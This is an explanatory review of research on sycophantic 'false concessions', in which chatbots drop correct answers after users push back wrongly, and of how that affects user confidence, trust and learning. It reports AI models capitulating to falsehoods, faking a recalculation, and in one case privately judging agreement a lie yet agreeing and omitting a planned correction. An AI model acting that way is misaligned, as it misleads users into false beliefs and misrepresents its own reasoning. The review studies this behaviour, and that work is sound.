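# Effects of AI false concessions on user trust, belief and learning

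## What is a false concession, and how often do assistants make one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text and then from ratings of which replies people like. Users often dispute those replies, sometimes rightly. A false concession happens when an assistant gives a right answer, the user makes a mistaken correction (wrongly claims that the answer is wrong), and the assistant drops its answer and endorses the user's. It is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating users ahead of accuracy. The ratings are part of the cause. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts earlier research which found that human raters favour agreeable answers over correct ones, as do the models that learn from their judgments.

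Suppose a user asks why summer is warmer than winter. The assistant correctly answers that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and gets longer days and more direct light. The user objects that this can't be right, because the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. The assistant apologises, agrees, and says that the shorter distance makes summer warm. But the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter, and if distance caused the seasons, Norway and Australia would have summer at the same time. The assistant has endorsed the user's misconception, which is a stable false belief about how something works.

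### Four cases that can look alike

In any dispute of this kind the user may be right or wrong, and the assistant may yield or hold firm.

| | Assistant yields | Assistant holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **User is wrong** | False concession: the assistant gives up the tilt for distance | The right answer stands |
| **User is right** | Justified revision, provided the user gave a good reason or new evidence | The assistant's error stands |

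The grid is a slight simplification, since both parties can be wrong and an assistant can soften an answer without giving it up. An assistant can also reach the right answer by giving in to a user who is correct but has offered no reason, which is luck rather than a revision on the merits. Some researchers call every change under pressure sycophancy, "progressive" when a wrong answer becomes right and "regressive" when a right one becomes wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does not use the "progressive" label for its own results, because following a user who is correct may simply be proper updating.

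*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) scores assistants on correction selectivity, the ability to accept right corrections while resisting wrong ones. Across seven assistants and 600 multiple-choice items, willingness to update did not necessarily mean an assistant was selective. A model that never changes its answer isn't selective either, because it rejects good corrections along with bad ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) refers to this problem in its title.

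The seasons user believes that the bottom row of the grid applies. In a justified revision, that user would see the same sequence of objection, apology and new answer. The two cases differ only in who was right, and the user is mistaken about that.

The wording of the reply may not reveal a false concession either. In an exchange described by Huang and Zhang (2026) in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered a yes-or-no question after working through 54 rounds of arithmetic. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, the model announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value. Anyone skimming the reply would take it for careful rechecking.

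Users can judge a reply somewhat more reliably by checking whether it shows actual working. When another model in the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote out its recomputation, it usually ended up with the correct position. But if *Why we believe chatbots* is correct that trust depends more on fluency, confidence and responsiveness than on accuracy, few users check replies this way.

Sometimes the evidence that a concession is false is in reasoning the user doesn't see. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a conversation in which a simulated user insisted that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained for eleven turns that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, then agreed with the user on the twelfth. The reasoning it wrote before that reply identified agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but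 the note never appeared.

### How often assistants yield

Reports of false concessions go back at least to 2023, when researchers argued with ChatGPT over puzzles it had solved correctly. It often accepted invalid arguments, replying in one case, "You are correct! I apologize for my mistake" (The Week, 2023). *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after disagreement in 14.7% of cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites this figure. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the old rates are weak evidence of how often users get false concessions now.

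*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 newer models using 210 questions, split equally between facts, explanations and requests for advice, in seven domains from health and law to religion and history. Each model answered every question once. The researchers then applied scripted challenges to that fixed answer, so that differences between the second replies would come only from the challenge. The challenges questioned whether the claim was true, supported by evidence or consistent with established knowledge, whether the model was competent or had the right to advise, or whether its advice might do harm. Each kind came in three strengths; a factual challenge ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model sorted the resulting 32,340 replies, from 2,310 scenarios, by what had happened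 to the original claim.

The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Many replies apologised without changing anything. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 7B is about as small as DeepSeek 7B and abandoned its claim in only 1.8%.

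These percentages don't measure how often models make false concessions. The scripted user never proposes another answer, so the model has no specific mistake to agree with. "Abandoned" also covers replies that withdraw a suggestion about migraine tablets and send the user to a doctor, which may be sensible. Alnasser and colleagues checked the first answers only for the factual questions, where about 96% were correct. They did not check the explanations, which would include the seasons question. The labeling is also rough, since two human annotators chose the same one of the four labels only 69% of the time, though they agreed better on whether the model had kept or dropped its claim.

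The seasons user names a rival answer, which seems to add a good deal of pressure. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user proposes, and found that the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, while false counter-claims turned between 13% and 27.5% of initially correct judgments into wrong ones. So the survey's figures probably understate how often a model would give way to the seasons user. Even so, *Not One Belief* also found that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers without helping them fix wrong ones.

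A model that resists one kind of objection may give in to another. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models on about 760,000 replays of short scripted exchanges, each matched with a control that was identical except that it left out the user's objection. They measured an objection's effect as the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. On moral questions, the effect on GPT-5 mini was 38.1 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, but only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Haiku 4.5, the effect was larger for mild disputes (21.7 points) than for stated opinions (13.1). The models' ranking under stated opinions had almost no relation to their ranking under plain disputes. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect from either kind of objection.

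The same experiments show that the rate of changed answers can mislead on its own, because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. On arithmetic problems with a known solution, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 points under the contrary opinion. Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, giving up right answers more readily by 16.5 points.

Tang and colleagues ran the recent test that most resembles the seasons exchange. They used 100 questions that rest on a false premise and had a language model play a user who firmly believes the premise, never concedes, and brings a new argument every turn. They counted a collapse only when the assistant asserted the false premise as its own claim, as a general truth and without conditions. The first turn is the question itself, so five turns include at most four objections.

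| Model | No correct answer in the first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The collapse columns include the questions in the first column, so the share of right answers abandoned is slightly lower than they show. The last column describes a user who is probably more stubborn than most people. Tailored arguments also matter a lot. When the researchers gave DeepSeek a fixed script of objections instead, its five-turn rate fell from 50% to 20%. Still, even the most resistant of the four assistants endorsed a falsehood about a quarter of the time after at most four objections, which is not an extraordinary number to raise with a chatbot.

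Two results from November 2026 suggest that assistants give up many correct answers when challenged. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model ended with 59.6% of its answers correct when given no special instructions, and 81.9% when told to put accuracy above agreement. Some of the wrong answers will have been wrong from the start. UNESCO and University College London, in a report on climate information, challenged correct answers from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share, mostly at the first objection, according to Illingworth (2026) in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, who notes that the report gives no results by model. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) also reported this finding. Illingworth then tried false climate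 claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave in.

These rates may already be dropping. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) relays a University of Cincinnati statement that AI companies have made substantial changes to address sycophancy since its researchers showed that repeated pushback works. The evidence so far suggests that recent assistants usually keep a right answer after one vague objection but are much less reliable when a user names a wrong answer and persists.

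### What can change in the user

A false concession could affect four things in a person, and these may not change together. The user in the seasons example might become more confident that distance from the sun causes the seasons, yet think less of the assistant for not sticking to its answer.

**Belief** is what a person takes to be true, and researchers usually ask about it before and after a conversation. **Confidence** is how likely the person thinks their answer is to be right, often on a scale from 0 to 100. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) shows why studies need to measure both. In 21.0% of cases, participants switched to the AI's side when it opposed them, and in another 28.7% they kept their view and held it more strongly after the AI confirmed it. The user in the seasons example already believes that distance from the sun causes the seasons, so asking only about belief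 before and after the conversation would show no change. The harm would show in the user's confidence, or in a comparison with a similar user whose assistant had held firm. It would also show in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Someone whose confidence in a false answer rises from 60 to 90 is worse calibrated, even though they haven't changed their mind.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes **trust**, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from **reliance**, which is whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers mostly measure trust with ratings, and *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* divides the beliefs behind it into beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity. An assistant that gives way could plausibly seem more benevolent but less competent, and a single overall trust score would hide both changes.

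The standard way to measure reliance is the judge-adviser experiment, in which a person answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the final question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for a wrong answer. Anyone who switched was relying on the assistant over a correct answer they had been confident in.

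This measure can't detect reliance after a false concession, because the assistant's new answer is the one the user already had. Reliance can only be measured on the next question. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a procedure that would work for this. After each trial, participants rated their own confidence and the AI's likely accuracy on the next one, both from 0 to 100, and rated their trust again. The study also tracked when they handed the task over to the AI.

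**Learning** is what the person can do afterwards without the assistant. A good test uses a fresh problem, since a learner can memorise the word "tilt" and still be unable to explain why Australia has its summer in December. The conference paper *Position: Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* argues that tutoring depends on "corrective friction", which means bringing misconceptions into the open and challenging them supportively. Its benchmark includes students who insist that their notes support them, similar to the seasons user. However, the benchmark tests the tutors, not what the students go on to learn.

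### Three grades of evidence

A **direct** study would measure outcomes in a user who is wrong, after an assistant that was right at first yields to them. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate this event. Most experiments on yielding use simulated users, who have no beliefs to change.

In **near** studies, the assistant agrees with a user's error from the start, as if the user in the seasons example had opened with the distance theory and the assistant had confirmed it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is a near study that uses a sampling problem to model how agreeable replies shape beliefs.

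Similar studies concern opinions, human advisers or robots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines personal conflicts, with measures including how right people feel, how likely they are to repair the relationship and how much they trust the AI. Naveed and Fain studied something closer to a false concession. They instructed one version of their assistant to move towards the user's view whenever the user pushed back, and recorded the opinions, confidence and trust of 200 people across four versions. But the topics were content moderation, the four-day working week and single-use plastics, where the assistant had no right answer to abandon.

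Near and direct evidence differ substantially because the user in a near study never sees the right answer or the assistant's retreat from it. Watching the retreat might feel like winning an argument and leave the user more confident in their view than plain agreement would. It might equally suggest that the assistant will say anything, making its agreement count for less.

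## Why would an assistant's agreement make a false belief feel surer?

How much a concession should sway a user depends on how often the assistant concedes to people who are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives the exact amount. The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds that a belief is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

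### The seasons dispute in numbers

Suppose the seasons user considers only two answers, distance and tilt, and starts out 60% sure of distance. Those are odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The user also thinks the assistant gets such questions right 80% of the time. The percentages here are illustrative.

The assistant answers "tilt". It would give that answer 20% of the time if distance were right and 80% if tilt were right, so the likelihood ratio for distance is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The odds fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the user should be about 27% sure of distance.

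The user objects anyway, and the assistant concedes. If the user assumes that the assistant yields to 90% of right corrections and only 10% of wrong ones, a concession is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely when the user is right. The user's odds therefore rise from 0.375 to 0.375 × 9 = 3.375, a probability of about 77%, which leaves the user surer that distance is the answer than before asking.

Suppose the assistant yields to 80% of wrong corrections. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and the odds are 0.42, so a user who knew the true rate would be justified in moving only from 27% to about 30% confidence. Since the user's reasoning was valid, the whole gap between 30% and 77% comes from one mistaken assumption about the assistant.

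| Share of wrong corrections the assistant yields to (it yields to 90% of right ones) | Likelihood ratio of a concession | Warranted confidence in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 77% |
| 22.5% | 4 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 40% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 30% |
| 90% | 1 | 27% |

The second row is the break-even point. The assistant's first answer divided the user's odds by four, so a concession must multiply them by more than four to justify the user ending up surer than at the start. All four assistants that Tang and colleagues tested collapsed more than 22.5% of the time within five turns. If they yield to 90% of right corrections, a concession from any of them leaves the user's justified confidence below the initial 60%.

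How much information a concession carries depends on the ratio between how often the assistant accepts good corrections and how often it defers to false claims. Making an assistant concede less often may not improve that ratio. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the two behaviors draw on partly overlapping components inside models, so reducing one risks reducing the other. If training halved both rates, from 90% and 80% to 45% and 40%, concessions would be rarer but each would carry as little information as before.

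In this example, winning the argument persuades the user less than plain agreement would. If the assistant had endorsed distance in its first answer, the user's odds would have risen from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86%, compared with 77% after a concession. A concession would persuade more only if the user believed that the assistant yields to fewer than about 6% of wrong corrections.

But a user who has dropped to 27% has mostly accepted the tilt and has little reason to object. People who object have probably dismissed the first answer. If the user stayed at 60% and then took the concession at face value, they would end up at 93%. Their reasoning would no longer be sound, because they would be ignoring the assistant when it disagrees and believing it when it agrees.

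### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths study the examples and facts an agreeable assistant supplies, rather than its verdicts. In their model, a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h*, at random according to those probabilities and tells the assistant which one.

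An unbiased assistant ignores h* and offers data from the world as it is. As the data pile up, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the truth. A sycophantic assistant offers data that would be typical if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum runs over all hypotheses h′. The average belief of a whole population of such users is this expression averaged over every hypothesis they might state and every datum they might then receive. The chance of receiving d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which is the same sum as the denominator. The two cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief the population started with.

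Suppose that, of a hundred copies of the seasons user, sixty tell the assistant that distance causes the seasons and forty say tilt does. Suppose also that a fact favouring distance turns up 75% of the time if distance is right and 25% of the time if tilt is right. Of the sixty, 45 get a fact favouring distance and 15 get one favouring tilt. Of the forty, 10 get a fact favouring distance and 30 get one favouring tilt. The 55 users who get a fact favouring distance rise to 82% confidence in distance, and the other 45 fall to 33%. The average across all hundred is still exactly 60%.

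With more rounds, about sixty users approach certainty that distance explains the seasons and about forty that tilt does, though none of them has learned anything about the seasons. An unbiased assistant would have moved nearly all of them to tilt. Batista and Griffiths stress that this can happen to unbiased users, as long as they believe the data are independent of what they said. They then tested the prediction on people in a rule-guessing game.

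A false concession partly fits this model. The assistant's second answer depends on what the user proposed, but the user treats it as new information about the world. Concessions also tend to come with supporting reasons, such as the claim that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, which act like data sampled from the user's hypothesis.

But "You're right" is a verdict, and its weight depends on what the user believes about the assistant, which the derivation leaves out. Repeating the verdict adds no evidence, whereas five new facts would count five times. The cancellation also fails. If an assistant always endorses the stated theory and users think the assistant is 80% accurate, the sixty move to 86% and the forty to 27%, which raises the average to about 62%, slightly further from the truth. The model also omits the correct answer that the user saw first. Ordinary chatbots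 are also less one-sided than the model assumes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested one that favoured the user's leaning but still raised opposing points.

### One opinion counted twice

After the concession, the assistant's answer repeats the user's distance theory, which looks like a second opinion even though it is a copy of the first. Psychologists call this spurious consensus, meaning agreement among sources that are not independent of one another.

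Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, studied how agreement affects confidence by asking people to estimate the calories in foods and then showing them other people's estimates. According to the extract in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants estimated the calories in, for instance, a cup of yogurt, rated their confidence, saw three advisers' estimates, and could then revise their own. On half the trials, participants read on screen that the three estimates had been drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they read that the three were among the closest in the pool to their own first estimate.

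Advice raised confidence only on the second kind of trial. Participants also bet on their final answers more often on those trials (58% against 42%). Yet they were more accurate with the independent opinions, as Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) reported in a conference abstract of the same title. People grew surer even though the explanatory line should have worked as a warning. The extract doesn't show whether that line or the closeness of the estimates produced the difference.

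The calorie participants knew where the opinions came from but failed to use that knowledge. The Bayesian user, by contrast, has a false belief about the assistant and would recover on learning how often it actually yields. Yaniv and colleagues propose that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement even when it is spurious. Both tendencies would hurt the seasons user. The only independent opinion in the conversation was the assistant's first answer, which favoured tilt.

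Yousif et al. (2019) found a similar "illusion of consensus", in which agreement that traces back to a single source convinces people much as real agreement does. The illusion appeared even right after participants had said that a true consensus was more believable than a false one. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes later experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues, whose participants were more convinced by true consensus when the relationship between the sources was unambiguous, but still did not completely discount false consensus. One explanation Connor Desai offers is that repetition makes a claim familiar, and familiarity alone may be enough to raise confidence. If so, an assistant that restates the distance theory in fluent prose would make the user more confident in it, whether or not the user reasons about the assistant's motives.

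In a chat, the user can easily see how the assistant's opinion is related to their own, because they have just watched the assistant change its answer. But a user who thinks the assistant rechecked the facts will count its new answer as independent.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a hundred rounds of conversation between a user and a sycophantic chatbot. They wanted to explain reports of users who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

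In their model some claim is either true or false, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen with probabilities that match their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, each of which points to the right answer with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot picks one to report. In an impartial round it chooses at random and tells the truth. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, and may invent it. The share of sycophantic rounds runs from 0 to 100%.
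4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false answer. Each reported fact shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so to become that sure, a user must see twelve more facts pointing to the false answer than to the true one. This happened very rarely with an impartial chatbot, but half the users became that sure with a fully sycophantic one. Its replies contain no information about the world, so each user becomes convinced of whichever answer they happened to lean towards early on. The chatbot does this without trying to persuade anyone. It chooses replies that match the user's opinion, which strengthens the opinion and makes the user more likely to voice it again.

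A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but significantly less often at every level. The researchers then tried two remedies, separately and together. One restricted the chatbot to true facts but still let it choose which to report. The other told users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and left them to work out how sycophantic it was.

| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot may only select true facts |
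|---|---|---|
| **Unsuspecting user** | False certainty climbs to 50% of conversations at full sycophancy | Less common, but above the impartial baseline from 10% sycophancy |
| **Informed user** | Much less common; above baseline from 10% to 50% sycophancy, declining from 60% | Less common than for unsuspecting users; above baseline from 20% |

The most blatant flattery doesn't fool informed users, because they soon notice when a chatbot nearly always agrees. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, especially when the chatbot selects true facts instead of inventing false ones, so the sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true facts misled informed users more than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics showing that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

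The remaining risk is small for any one person. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of the possible chatbots will reach 99% certainty of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, whatever strategy the chatbot uses. That limit is an average over the levels of sycophancy the person considers possible. Across hundreds of millions of users, it could still mean a great many people.

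Suspicion also does harm, because an informed user who decides that the chatbot is worthless stops learning from it and stays at the initial belief, which for the seasons user is 60% in favour of a falsehood. The assistant's first answer helps here if the assistant gave it before it had any sign of the user's view, because that answer remains informative no matter how readily the assistant later gives in.

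By the same logic, a single concession can make the false belief stronger and the assistant less credible. Suppose the seasons user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be discerning (yielding to 10% of wrong corrections) or a pushover (yielding to 80%). A concession should then raise the user's confidence in the distance explanation from 27% to about 43%, and the probability that the assistant is a pushover from 50% to 72%.

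Several assumptions limit how much the simulations reveal about real users. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% in leading models, but switches from right to wrong answers were much rarer. Their chatbot can't retract a statement, so a fact supporting tilt as the cause of the seasons, followed by one supporting distance, would cancel out. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model that builds on this one, concludes that outside evidence can reverse a spiral if it is strong and authentic enough. In the seasons example, hearing from someone in Australia that it is summer there in December might be enough.

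### Wishful thinking, and how to detect it

In all these accounts except spurious consensus, users reason correctly from a false or incomplete picture of the assistant. The older explanation is that the users' own reasoning is biased. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Some of this bias needs no motive, because people test an idea by looking for cases that would fit it. For example, a user who believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun may ask whether the Earth is nearer in summer, but not when Australia has its summer. Motivated reasoning is the stronger claim that people distort evidence to favour what they want to be true.

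The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate, because a perfect Bayesian also trusts sources more when they agree with what it already believes. Before any dispute, the seasons user should give the assistant's answer an 86% chance of being right if it is "distance" but only 73% if it is "tilt", because the user already thought distance was more likely.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Participants judged which source had sent the message. Since they thought both directions were equally likely, a Bayesian would have learned nothing about the source from the message. But on political topics, people rated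 messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Ratings on neutral topics fell in between.

Few people's beliefs about the seasons are political, but most people would like to have been right. Participants in Thaler's experiment also favoured flattering messages about their own performance, and "You're right, I apologise" is closer to those than to a political message.

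An experiment could separate the explanations by telling users the assistant's true yield rates. It would also include bystanders who hold the same belief with the same confidence but take no part in the argument. If users had merely misjudged the assistant, their confidence should drop to around 30%. If people overlook that the assistant copied its answer, both arguers and bystanders should stay too confident. If the pleasure of being right makes people surer, arguers should stay more confident than bystanders.

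The nearest existing evidence comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce people's sense of being in the right. They seem not to have discounted the chatbot's agreement, even though they knew it was biased.

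The effect sizes make that reading less certain. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and the sense of being right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the wording of the warning. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the two drops were nearly equal. The warnings barely reduced trust, so even an ideal reasoner would have changed their mind very little.

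## Do people leave more confident in false beliefs after an assistant agrees?

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the hidden rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then showed three more numbers, and the participant guessed and rated again. A third round followed, and most people finished the whole study in about five minutes. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but people who see 2-4-6 tend to guess narrower rules, such as even numbers that go up by two.

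Wason's participants proposed their own examples, mostly ones that fitted their guess. In this version the AI supplied the examples, and the researchers varied how it chose them. One group saw examples that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who guessed "increases by 2". Another saw examples that followed the rule but did not fit the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third saw random even numbers from a fixed list, regardless of their guess. For the remaining two groups, the AI chose the examples itself. In one, it was told to validate the participant enthusiastically, and in the other, it was told only to run the game.

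| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Its own choice, while validating the participant | 11.8% | Plotted without a printed figure |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Its own choice, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

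About 94% of the people who used the unmodified chatbot finished with a wrong rule, yet the group's average confidence, which includes the few who were right, rose slightly. False confidence is best measured among the people who saw examples that fit their guess and never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points, while it fell by 15.8 among people who saw examples that contradicted their guess and never found the rule. Confidence fell by an average of 57 points among people who saw random examples, and most of that loss was warranted because seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule at the end.

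In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples, perhaps because repeated wrong guesses are discouraging. But dropout can't explain the difference in confidence. Even if every missing person in the random group had gained the maximum 100 points, the group's average would still have fallen by about 32. The discovery rates are a little less certain. If 16% of the random group also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, which is still four times the unmodified chatbot's rate.

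Surprisingly, examples chosen to break a guess helped only half as much as random ones. Their 14.1% isn't reliably different from the 8.4% for examples that fit the guess, and it is significantly higher than the unmodified chatbot's 5.9% only on a one-sided test. This is probably because an example can refute one guess without refuting similar wrong ones. Someone who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "increases by 2" but can still believe "goes up in equal steps" or "increasing even numbers". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out all three. The confidence figures fit this explanation, since people who saw guess-breaking examples lost far less confidence than the random group, as they would if they kept finding new rules that seemed to work. An assistant that only objects to what the user has just said may therefore teach less than one that describes the world without regard to the user's theory.

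Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Their test was lenient, because it treated two groups as equivalent if their confidence changes differed by less than 11.3 points. The unmodified group's confidence rose by only 5.4 points, so the same test would have counted that gain as equivalent to no change. The evidence for a difference between the unmodified chatbot and the random examples is much stronger.

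This evidence comes close to answering the question. The beliefs were false and the AI's examples supported them, but participants had formed them only minutes earlier, about an arbitrary rule they had no reason to care about. Batista and Griffiths think deep-seated beliefs might be harder to shift, or the effect might be stronger on sensitive subjects, where developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence. They did not follow up with participants to see whether the extra confidence lasted.

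### Errors of fact

The seasons user's mistaken belief is about the world, and they have probably held it for years. No published study appears to report separately how an assistant's plain agreement affects people's confidence in such a belief. Experiments on AI advice have tested several related questions, with conflicting results.

In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed skin lesions, saw the opinion of a fictitious AI, and assessed the lesions again. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. But the AI had introduced many of these errors. The average change in confidence doesn't separate doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one from doctors whose own mistake the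 AI endorsed.

In other medical studies, by contrast, incorrect advice lowered users' confidence in their decisions. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cites two such studies and one exception. Average confidence could fall even if it rose among users whose mistaken judgments the advice confirmed, because wrong advice also contradicts users who were right.

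*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) is more informative about AI disagreement than agreement. Participants judged pairs of faces, saw advice that contradicted them, and then decided again. They were less confident when they ended up wrong than when they correctly rejected bad advice. So an assistant that contradicts a mistaken user might make them less confident even if they don't change their answer. But difficult pairs of faces might also cause both the errors and the doubt, with the advice having little effect.

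How confident the AI seems may matter too. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made a decision alone, then made it again with advice from an AI. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0, and it was even smaller when their final decision agreed with the AI's. These averages include both right and wrong predictions. If the same effect holds for wrong ones, a confident "You're absolutely right" would leave the user who thinks distance from the sun causes the seasons more sure of it than a hesitant concession would.

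Naveed and Fain cite one experiment on actual misconceptions. In it, Bo et al. found that sycophantic help with a technical task could keep people from correcting their false beliefs. This finding doesn't show whether people became more confident in those beliefs.

### Political opinions

The larger experiments on agreement concern opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 preprint that seems to have no journal version, reports three of them with a total of 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their views, some with a version instructed to question their views, and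 some with the standard chatbot. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the chat. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief chat on a subject that most Americans had heard argued many times.

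The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed with it without giving facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than people whose chatbot disagreed. Without facts, the two groups didn't differ. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

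For the seasons user, this suggests that the explanation after the apology matters more than the apology. "You're right, I'm sorry" may be pleasant to read but do little to change what the user believes, whereas a paragraph on how sunlight weakens with distance gives them something new to believe. The evidence is indirect, because the facts-free groups might have differed by two or three points without the experiment detecting it.

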